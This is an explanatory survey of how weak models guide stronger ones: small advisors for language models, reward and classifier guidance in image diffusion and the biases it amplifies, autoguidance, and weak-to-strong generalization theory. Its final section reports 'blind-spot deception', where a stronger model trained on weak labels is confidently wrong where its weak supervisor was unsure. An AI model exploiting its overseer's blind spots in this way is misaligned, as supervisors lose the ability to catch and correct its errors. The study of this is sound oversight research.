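Many of the strongest models are available only as online services, and users can't change their word probabilities. A small model can still write advice and add it to the prompt. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small models from the Qwen family to do this, rewarding them when the advised model did well. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini drafted answers to US tax problems, then revised each draft after an advisor commented on it. Accuracy was 64.8% without advice, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained advisor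 also raised the accuracy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%.

A small model's advice doesn't always affect the larger model's output. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui et al., 2026), which used advisors with 8 billion parameters for Gemini and Claude, gives the example of an agent that already searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice about the number can fix that mistake, while more detailed advice about searching changes nothing. The advisor can also give no advice.

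But models often follow bad advice even when they could do better alone. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found that putting a wrong answer with a false explanation before multiple-choice questions raised the error rate of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 1% to 67%. Showing the model a correct worked answer before the advice protected it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that misleading directions made Command A and GPT-4.1 mini reach fewer destinations even when they had the full map. In both studies the researchers supplied the bad advice deliberately, so the results show how a generator responds to errors but not how often a small advisor makes them.

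The effect also depends on what the generator can do alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a suggested answer can help a weak solver and mislead a strong one. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, even a wrong suggestion close to the right answer raised the success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a generator inherits a small advisor's biases through written advice. The closest evidence comes from the tax problems, where the untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points. But that figure doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 mini copied the advisor's mistakes or made new ones while revising answers that had been right.

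## What happens when a scoring model guides an image generator?

Guidance can change the colour of every pixel in an image by any amount, whereas a language model's guide can only raise or lower the probabilities of words on a fixed list.

Most image generators use diffusion. During training, a network receives pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the clean picture. To make an image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. At each step, the network's prediction gives a direction in which to change the noisy image x. This direction approximates the gradient of log p(x), the direction that increases the image's probability fastest.

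Classifier guidance adds a second direction from another model:

new direction = generator's direction + s × ∇ log p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to a class c, such as "goldfish", for the noisy image x, and ∇ is the gradient. The guidance scale s sets how strongly the classifier steers the generator.

Many recent generators use a variant that needs no classifier. It compares the generator's prediction for a prompt with its prediction for a blank prompt and exaggerates the difference.

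### Why gradients can exploit a guide

Best-of-n can select a high-scoring flaw only if one of the candidates already has it. The scoring model's gradient directly shows which changes to an image would raise its score, including changes that no candidate would contain.

Suppose the brightness of a generator's images follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a guide's score mistakenly rises by one for each unit of brightness. At brightness x, the generator pushes the brightness by −x, back towards the average. The guide pushes it by s, the guidance strength, so the two balance at a brightness of s. The brightest of 100 unguided images would have a brightness of about 2.5 on average. With s at 10, guidance would pull images towards a brightness of 10, which the generator alone would exceed less than once in 10²³ images.

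Classifier guidance is meant to follow the same reweighting rule as reinforcement learning, with the classifier's log-probability as the score. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that it doesn't, because reweighting images before adding noise gives a different result from reweighting them afterwards. In the paper's example, two classes of data never overlap. A perfect classifier gives everything in the right class a probability of one, so raising the guidance scale should change nothing. But as the scale rises, the samples crowd towards the edge of their class farthest from the other class. If the classes were cats and dogs, strong guidance towards "cat" would produce the cats least like dogs.

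Even a perfect classifier can therefore distort the output. Small errors make the distortion worse, because a strongly guided sample can move outside the range of real data before returning, and errors there can stop it from coming back. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any amount of error, however small, there is a case in which a large enough guidance scale leaves nearly every sample outside that range. Their proofs concern very simple data, but they match the common experience that too much guidance distorts images.

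Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, observed a related problem in real generators. They trained one on pictures that each contained only triangles, only squares or only pentagons, then counted generated pictures that mixed the shapes. Guiding the generator towards a class fixed in advance reduced these mistakes by 11%, while guiding it towards whichever class the classifier rated most probable at each step reduced them by 74%. They explain that when the starting noise doesn't suit the chosen class, the classifier has to steer strongly and the image can overshoot.

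The classifier helped even though it could only recognise shapes and was in that sense less capable than the generator. But the more flexible method can favour classes that the classifier identifies easily. When Triaridis and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, some classes appeared too often in the output.

Gradients don't always give a guide much more influence. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for starting noise that would lead to high-scoring ImageNet pictures, with and without a classifier's gradient. The gradient made the search improve faster at first but gave no significant advantage as computing time increased. Both searches changed only the starting noise, whereas classifier guidance alters the picture directly.

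### Sexualised images and changed faces

Changing the starting noise can still transform the people in an image. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used gradients from reward models to improve the noise while keeping the generator frozen. At each step, the generator made an image, the reward model scored it, and the system adjusted the noise to raise the score:

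new noise = old noise + η × ∇[K(noise) + λ × R(image, prompt)]

R is the reward model's score, λ is the weight on that score, η is the step size, and K is a penalty that regulates the noise. The researchers ran 100 steps with each of three generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

Three of the reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, had learned from people's preferences between images. The researchers also used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and a predictor of aesthetic quality. These guides could rate images but not make them, and they were not always smaller than the generators. PickScore and HPS have about a billion parameters each, more than PixArt-α's image network but fewer than SDXL-Turbo's.

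As a control, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a formula that measures only the amount of fine detail in an image. The formula rewards detail according to the paper's main text but penalises it according to the supplement. Either way, it was not trained on any data, so it gives an idea of what optimisation does without learned preferences.

The first test used prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". One classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation, and another program measured how much of the visible person was bare skin. PickScore caused the largest increases, raising the share of images flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male ones.

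PickScore's preference may come from its training data. Anonymous visitors to a web app created the data by typing prompts and choosing between the resulting images, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. But Abdel Magid and colleagues did not retrain PickScore without sexual images, so the source remains uncertain.

The second test used prompts that named a job but no race or gender. The researchers first searched for starting noise that would make the generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor. Then they optimised that noise with each reward model. They labelled the people in the images by using CLIP to compare each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender.

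After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, this method labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Among all non-White subjects, the share that changed to White was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. White subjects almost always stayed White.

The reward models probably caused much of this shift, though the generators' own biases might explain some of it. If a generator usually produces White doctors, the noise that produces a Black doctor is unusual, and almost any change to it might bring back the usual result. But Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White subjects then mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward, more of the other subjects became Black. If changing the noise merely returned the generator to its usual output, the direction of optimisation wouldn't matter.

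The reward models' scores on matched images, which differed mainly in the person's race or gender, support this explanation. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest, even with unflattering captions such as "a photo of a dishonest person", and they also changed the most faces to White. CLIP had a weaker racial preference and caused a smaller shift.

The reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. But they also scored men higher in many jobs with a female majority, while the reverse did not happen. Optimising with ImageReward turned more than 39% of images of women into images of men, and optimising with CLIP turned more than 26%. The matched images were imperfect, since some also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. They also don't explain why PickScore increased nudity, because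 they weren't designed to vary clothing.

The classifiers that measured these changes can err too. The one for sexual content may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, which would exaggerate the gap, although the measure of bare skin shows a gap in the same direction. The race labels are harder to trust because they rely on CLIP, and both HPS and PickScore are retrained versions of CLIP, so optimisation could change a label without an equivalent change in the face. The paper shows examples in which the person has clearly changed, but the percentages come from automatic labels.

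### A preference for attractive faces

A preference for attractive people may explain some of the changes to faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked them to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference. As with the toxicity labels used to detoxify text, a guide that learns from such judgments can also learn their bias.

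To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features of faces, such as hair colour, makeup and attractiveness. Of these, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from four of the five models trained on human preferences, with correlations from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30, whose human raters were told to give less weight to personal taste. CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, which were not trained on people's choices between generated images, showed no such pattern. Editing a face to be more attractive can change other things in the picture, but HPSv3, a newer version of HPSv2.1, also gave higher scores to attractive faces in real photographs, with a correlation of 0.35.

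The researchers then used HPSv2.1 to optimise the starting noise for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model rated the attractiveness of the resulting faces from 0 to 1. With PixArt-α, the average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, and with SDXL-Turbo it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but its scores rose as the faces matched the prompt less. It evidently scored attractive faces higher by more than any penalty for ignoring the word "unattractive".

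Optimisation also changed people's apparent age and gender. In a test with 300 PixArt-α images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age became younger. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who used ImageReward and CLIP with prompts about jobs, found many changes from female to male. The direction of a gender shift therefore seems to depend on the reward model, the prompt or both.

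The model that rated attractiveness learned from human labels, so its ratings reflect the tastes of particular raters. It agreed with human labels 81% of the time on a test set, and an error rate of that size is unlikely to produce a rise from 0.15 to 0.87. Mannering and colleagues also show that a simple correction can remove most of the correlation by adjusting each score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 and one generator, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the correction on finished images, so the result doesn't show how a generator would behave under a corrected guide.

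### Choosing among finished images

Scorers can also rerank finished images, as metrics rerank translations. Ma and colleagues generated about 96 images for each of 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, and used different scorers to pick one per prompt. The scorers had roughly half a billion parameters or fewer, so they were weak guides in both size and ability. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also rated the chosen images out of 100.

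| Scorer that chose the image | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward score | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank from all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, and the images it selected matched the prompts slightly less well, as measured by CLIP. The images CLIP selected matched better but had lower aesthetic scores. But these differences were small, and Gemini rated every scorer's selections above the unguided images.

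Ma and colleagues argue that the damage stays small because every chosen image is still one the generator would naturally produce. That protects individual images, but the set as a whole can still lose variety. When the team used classifiers to choose ImageNet images, more searching made the images more realistic on average but less varied, as the choices clustered around whatever the classifier scored highest.

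Another generator, Infinity, showed similar trade-offs in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025). Infinity is a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture from tokens in 13 stages of increasing detail, without diffusion. Choosing among 390 images with the aesthetic predictor raised the average aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.19 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.67. Choosing with CLIP lowered the aesthetic score to 5.83.

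They also found what looks like a blind spot in ImageReward. On a test of prompts that specify where objects should be, such as a giraffe on the right, Infinity scored 0.26 without a guide and 0.27 when ImageReward chose among 195 images. The score rose to 0.36 when the choice was made by LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model that can answer questions about pictures. Infinity could evidently produce better layouts, but ImageReward seldom picked them. On textures, however, ImageReward did slightly better than the larger guide, with 0.74 against 0.72.

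ImageReward did improve layouts in the experiments with FLUX.1-dev, where the layout score rose from 0.24 to 0.32, so the blind spot is only partial. How much a guide's blind spot matters may depend on how else a particular generator's images with good layouts differ from those with bad ones.

### Subtracting a weaker model's errors

A weak model can also help by showing a generator what to avoid. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, call this method autoguidance. The guide is a smaller, less trained version of the generator, and both predict the clean image at every step. The system then moves away from the weak prediction:

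guided prediction = w × strong prediction − (w − 1) × weak prediction

With w at 1, the weak model has no effect. Suppose a pixel's correct brightness is 100, the strong model predicts 104 and the weak model predicts 108. With w at 2, the guided prediction is 2 × 104 − 108 = 100, the correct brightness. Here the weak model errs in the same direction as the strong model but by more, so moving the prediction away from the weak model's corrects the strong model's error.

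This works only if the two models err in similar ways. If the weak model had predicted 96, the guided prediction would have been 112, worse than either model alone. If both had predicted 104, the guided prediction would also have been 104. More generally, if the weak model's error is k times the strong model's, the errors cancel when w = k/(k − 1).

Karras and colleagues tested the condition by damaging copies of a good image generator in controlled ways. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and the undamaged generator scored 2.56.

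In one test, they randomly switched off 5% of the strong copy's internal signals and 10% of the weak copy's. The copies had FIDs of 4.98 and 15.00 alone, but guiding the strong copy with the weak one gave an FID of 2.55, slightly better than the undamaged generator. In another test, they added extra noise to the inputs, with twice as much for the weak copy. The copies had FIDs of 3.96 and 9.73 alone, and guidance brought the FID to 2.56. But when one copy had missing signals and the other had noisy inputs, guidance didn't help at any value of w.

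The best values of w also fit the simple formula. If doubling the damage doubles the error, k is 2 and w should be 2. The best values were 2.25 for the missing signals and 2.00 for the noisy inputs.

Autoguidance also worked with undamaged generators. A small ImageNet generator's FID improved from 2.56 to 1.34 with an even smaller guide that had received a sixteenth of the generator's training. The largest generator's FID improved from 1.91 to 1.25, also with a smaller and less trained guide. Most of the benefit came from the guide's shorter training. For the small generator, a guide of the same size with less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller guide with full training gave 2.13. Damaging a copy of an ordinary generator did not produce a useful guide, presumably because the damage caused different kinds of errors from the generator's natural ones.

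Autoguidance uses the weak model's errors to correct the generator's own, whereas the word-by-word ratio method only cancels errors the small models share. But Karras and colleagues did not test autoguidance for particular biases, and FID measures overall quality and variety. If a weak copy drew White doctors even more often than the generator did, moving away from its predictions might make the output more balanced, but if it drew them less often, doing so could make the generator's bias worse.

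## When does a strong model trained on weak labels copy their errors?

Training on weak labels pushes a student to reproduce its guide's mistakes along with its correct answers. Yet students are often more accurate than the guides that labelled their data, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. They usually call the guide the supervisor.

### How much of the gap students close

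On each task, Burns and colleagues compared the small supervisor and the large student with another copy of the large model, which had learned from correct answers. This copy showed how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor. The main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 8 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40%. A student that only imitates its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

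All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR rose with student size on the language questions but fell in chess.

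Results were worst for reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, where PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. A reward model is itself a guide, so a developer who used weak labels to build a better one would have gained little over the weak model.

When the student is much larger than the model labelling its data, training models of intermediate size in between sometimes helps. In chess, Burns and colleagues had the smallest model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next, and so on. This increased the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students. The method helped only a little on language questions and not at all with reward models.

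### Counting copied mistakes

PGR doesn't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student has copied. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The large model might then do as follows:

| Large model's training | Right where the supervisor was right | Right where the supervisor was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 660 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 78% |
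| Correct answers | 660 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 90% |

The student repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 errors. The model trained on correct answers also makes 60 of them, so the student inherited 120, which account for 12 percentage points of accuracy. The student is still 8 points more accurate than its supervisor, so a student can improve on its supervisor while inheriting a large share of its errors.

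This student also agrees with its supervisor on 840 questions, or 84%, which is more than the supervisor's accuracy of 70%. That can happen only if the student repeats more of the supervisor's wrong answers than it rejects of the right ones. Burns and colleagues often found this pattern, and they conclude that students imitated some errors. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes that both models would have made anyway, like the 60 in the example.

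Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 for reward models. But finding that peak requires correct answers, which a real user of weak labels may not have.

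Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although a larger model has more capacity to memorise them. One explanation is that a large model has already learned much of what the task requires in its original training, so it needs only a few examples to apply it, while the supervisor's quirks are unfamiliar and take longer to learn. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, compares this earlier learning to a prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth.

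If that explanation is right, students should copy only the errors that are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of artificial labels that had the same accuracy. In one set they flipped the correct answers to random questions, and the student often kept improving throughout training because the errors had no pattern to learn. In another they flipped the answers to the longest questions, and the student picked up the errors much faster than it did with a real weak model's labels. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will inherit.

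They also made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question. The labels hadn't changed, but average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. This supports their concern about future models that can easily imitate human errors.

### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues replaced each weak label with a mixture:

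target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

They called this the confidence loss. Suppose the right answer to a question is no, the supervisor gives yes a probability of 70%, and the student gives it 10%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 70%. The confidence loss rounds the student's 10% to zero and averages it with the supervisor's 70%, giving the student's rounded answer a weight of α. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, so the student still answers no. α starts at zero and rises early in training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor.

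With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, however. The loss reinforces a student's confident answers whether or not they are right, so it would also make the student less likely to correct a confident mistake when the label is right. In the test that made copying trivial, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 4.6%, and results varied widely between tasks.

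EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to label data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence that it typically helps. The difference in size may explain this, because Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence loss with models of roughly these sizes.

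EleutherAI also tried letting the student relabel its own training data, and removing examples whose labels looked wrong given the student's internal activity. Neither method helped consistently, and results varied so much between datasets that EleutherAI recommends checking any student trained on weak labels against labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

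A geometric argument explains how a student can beat its supervisor without seeing a correct answer. Each model is treated as a point, and the distance between two models is the average squared difference between their numerical answers. The student can represent only some of these points. Training on weak labels moves it to the one closest to the supervisor, and the remaining distance is called the misfit.

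Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 9 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 5. The proof's two main assumptions are that the truth is one of the points the student can reach, and that the set of those points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of them.

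Call the supervisor w, the student s and the truth f. The line from s to f lies entirely within the reachable set, and s is already the closest reachable point to w, so a small step from s towards f can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at s between the directions to w and f must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

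‖w − f‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖²

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side is the misfit plus the student's error. Rearranging gives the theorem. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. That version adds error terms for both limitations.

Without such assumptions, disagreement can be a bad sign. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a more general bound:

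student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

With the same numbers, this allows an error as high as (3 + 2)², or 25. A student that differs from its supervisor may have corrected the supervisor's mistakes or added its own, and we can't tell which from the size of the misfit.

### Which errors get through

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that the student can reach the truth. For a student that projects the labels onto what it can represent, as in ordinary linear regression with unlimited data, they show that

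student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here A is the error the same student would have after training on correct labels, which is the lowest error it can reach given what it can represent. The supervisor's error is e, and Pe is the part of e that the student can represent. The student inherits an error of exactly ‖Pe‖², the average squared size of that part.

Suppose a supervisor marks handwritten essays and is too generous to long essays and to essays in blue ink. The student reads typed copies, so it can learn the preference for length but not the preference for blue ink. If ink colour is unrelated to the text, the errors about ink average out. A supervisor whose squared error of 9 comes only from ink would then produce a better student than one whose squared error of 4 comes only from length.

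Li and Cai give a small example in which the student's gain and its inherited error point in different directions. The features u, z and v are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product of u and z therefore averages to zero, so the average square of a sum such as 2u + z is the sum of its squared coefficients, 4 + 1 = 5. The supervisor labels every example with 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so with enough labels it learns 2u + z.

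If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, which gives a squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student's error is 1.5u + z − v, which gives a squared error of 4.25. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), the supervisor's error is 2.5u + z + 2v and the student's is 2.5u + z + v, which give squared errors of 11.25 and 8.25.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
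| Student's error with weak labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's error with correct labels | 1 | 1 |
| Inherited error | 3.25 | 7.25 |

In the first case the student does worse than its supervisor, because the supervisor was right about v and the student can't represent v. In the second case the supervisor was wrong about v, so the student does better than its supervisor by leaving v out. However, the student also inherits more than twice as much error in the second case as in the first.

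Without correct labels, the two cases are indistinguishable, because the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are the same, and the misfit is 1 in both. No amount of unlabelled data could show whether training on these labels helps or harms. In this example, a single correct, noise-free label would be enough to tell the cases apart, because u/2 + v is never zero and the label's sign would show which truth holds.

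### Errors that supervisors share

Adding more supervisors doesn't remove the need for correct labels. Li and Cai's example has a second supervisor, which gives the label −2u + z − v. The two supervisors' labels differ in their u and v terms but share the z term, which is in neither version of the truth. A student trained on an equal mixture of the two learns just z. Its error is 2.25 in both cases, well below the 4.25 or 8.25 it has with the first supervisor alone. Averaging cancels most of the supervisors' errors in u, leaving the student wrong by only u/2 there. But the error in z remains in full, as it would under any weights that add up to one.

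Comparing supervisors shows where their errors differ but can't reveal an error they all share, so their agreement about z isn't enough reason to trust it. The same labels would result if the truth were shifted by exactly the shared error and the supervisors didn't make that error. This is a serious limitation in practice, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Correct labels would also show how to weight the supervisors. If the truth is u/2 + v, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, which removes the rest of the error about u and lowers the student's total error to 2. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), the best weights are swapped. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to choose good weights depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved. There are always fewer of these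 differences than supervisors, however many features the student has.

### What linear theory leaves out

The formula for inherited error applies when the student's internal features stay fixed and training changes only a linear layer on top of them. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes the features too. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a large model's internal activity, using correct answers, and the classifiers averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the large model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, which couldn't happen if its features were fixed.

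The formula also seems to mispredict the effect of size. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes. The formula implies that a larger student able to represent everything a smaller one can, and more, would inherit at least as much error, and that a student able to represent everything would copy its supervisor exactly. It considers only whether a student can represent an error, but a real student has limited data and training time and learns some patterns long before others.

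In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, with the same capacity and training method. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the effects of noise in the supervisor's training data. That noise was random, but the supervisor repeats the resulting errors whenever it labels similar examples, so the errors in the student's training labels are systematic.

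When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the supervisor, adding too many labels still did harm if labels were in shortest supply, but extra labels only helped if the student's features were in shortest supply. They mention experiments with language models that also found that too many labels from another model can eliminate the student's advantage.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models that learn from one example at a time. It divides the student's error into parts due to a mismatch between what the two models can represent, noise passed on by the supervisor, and the student's own training. A strong student improves on a weak supervisor by filtering out much of the noise. This filtering doesn't correct errors the supervisor would still make however much data it had.

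### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers can study a systematic error using data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well, but it will tend to misclassify the minority of birds that appear against the other background.

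Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when the supervisor's and student's training data contain different shares of this minority. Their theory covers regression with a supervisor that mixes up the relevant and irrelevant features more than the student does. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited labels. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

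supervisor's error = k + (t − a)² D

student's error = 1 + (b − a)² D

The minority group's share is *a* in the supervisor's training data, *b* in the student's training data and *t* in the test data. *D* measures how different the groups look, and *k* (at least 2) measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the groups is.

Suppose k is 2, D is 20, and the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data and 50% in the test data. If the share in the student's data is also 40%, the student's error is 1, much better than the supervisor's 2.2. If it is only 10%, the student's error is 1 + 0.09 × 20, or 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. Adding more weak labels, however many, would not change this.

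A line fitted to data is most reliable near the average of that data. Similarly, a supervisor's labels are most reliable, on average, for a mix of groups like the one it learned from. When the student's data has a different mix, the supervisor's errors on the different groups no longer cancel out, and the student learns the remaining error as if it were part of the task.

In this theory, the supervisor's errors come from a limited amount of noisy data, not from a fixed preference for backgrounds, so the experiments are a better test of systematic bias. Liu and colleagues used four image datasets and five pre-trained vision models. In each pair, the supervisor was the model less accurate on the task. They kept each model's features fixed and trained only the final classifier, so the experiments are closer to the linear theory than fine-tuning a language model would be.

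When supervisors had learned from balanced data, students outperformed them by a wider margin as the minority's share of the students' data rose. Students also outperformed supervisors trained on the original imbalanced data when the students' data was equally imbalanced, but this advantage shrank as the students' data became more balanced. The supervisors and test sets stayed the same, so the students must have become less accurate. A developer who collects more balanced images and then has a biased model label them could therefore end up with a worse student.

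### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss function that is more forgiving of bad labels:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss, −ln p. When p is 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q at 0.5 is 1.8. A weak label to which the student gives a low probability therefore adds less to the loss.

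They tested the method where the mismatch was largest, when only the supervisor's data or only the student's data was balanced. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The table gives the average improvement over ordinary training on weak labels.

| Dataset | Features that tend to go together | Minority share in original data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
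| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | +7.02% | +21.14% |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.5% | +4.32% | +3.81% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog, and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | +7.50% | +7.73% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | +11.73% | Not defined |

All three failures involved the same vision model, MAE, in the setting with an imbalanced supervisor and balanced data for the student. In that setting, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, using all the examples lowered accuracy by 4.84 percentage points on average and 8.58 on the worst group, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by only 1.00 and 2.39 points.

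The selection works partly by removing many minority examples, because the student tends to be less confident about them. This makes the student's data more like the supervisor's. The worst group still benefits, probably because the supervisor's labels for the discarded examples were often wrong. If those labels were correct, discarding the examples could do harm. The improvements also don't measure how much bias remains, since they are relative to ordinary weak labels, not correct ones.

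### Confident mistakes where the supervisor was unsure

A supervisor can also leave a gap without teaching a particular error. Osooli and colleagues looked for cases where a weak Llama model was unsure which of two replies people preferred and a stronger Llama model was confidently wrong. They turned the probabilities each model gave to the two replies into a confidence score, from 0 (full confidence in the reply people did not prefer) to 1 (full confidence in the reply they did). They counted cases where the strong model scored below 0.25 and the weak model scored between 0.25 and 0.75.

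They call this "blind-spot deception" and measure it as the share of the strong model's errors that meet these conditions. The measure involves no intent to mislead. The weak model first learned from human preferences, either by imitating the preferred replies or through reinforcement learning. It then labelled new pairs of replies, and the strong model learned from those labels by one of the same two methods.

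| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Across the eight results, the share correlated strongly with how widely the strong model's confidence scores varied (rank correlation 0.929, or 0.893 without the extreme value of 45.7%). Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning.

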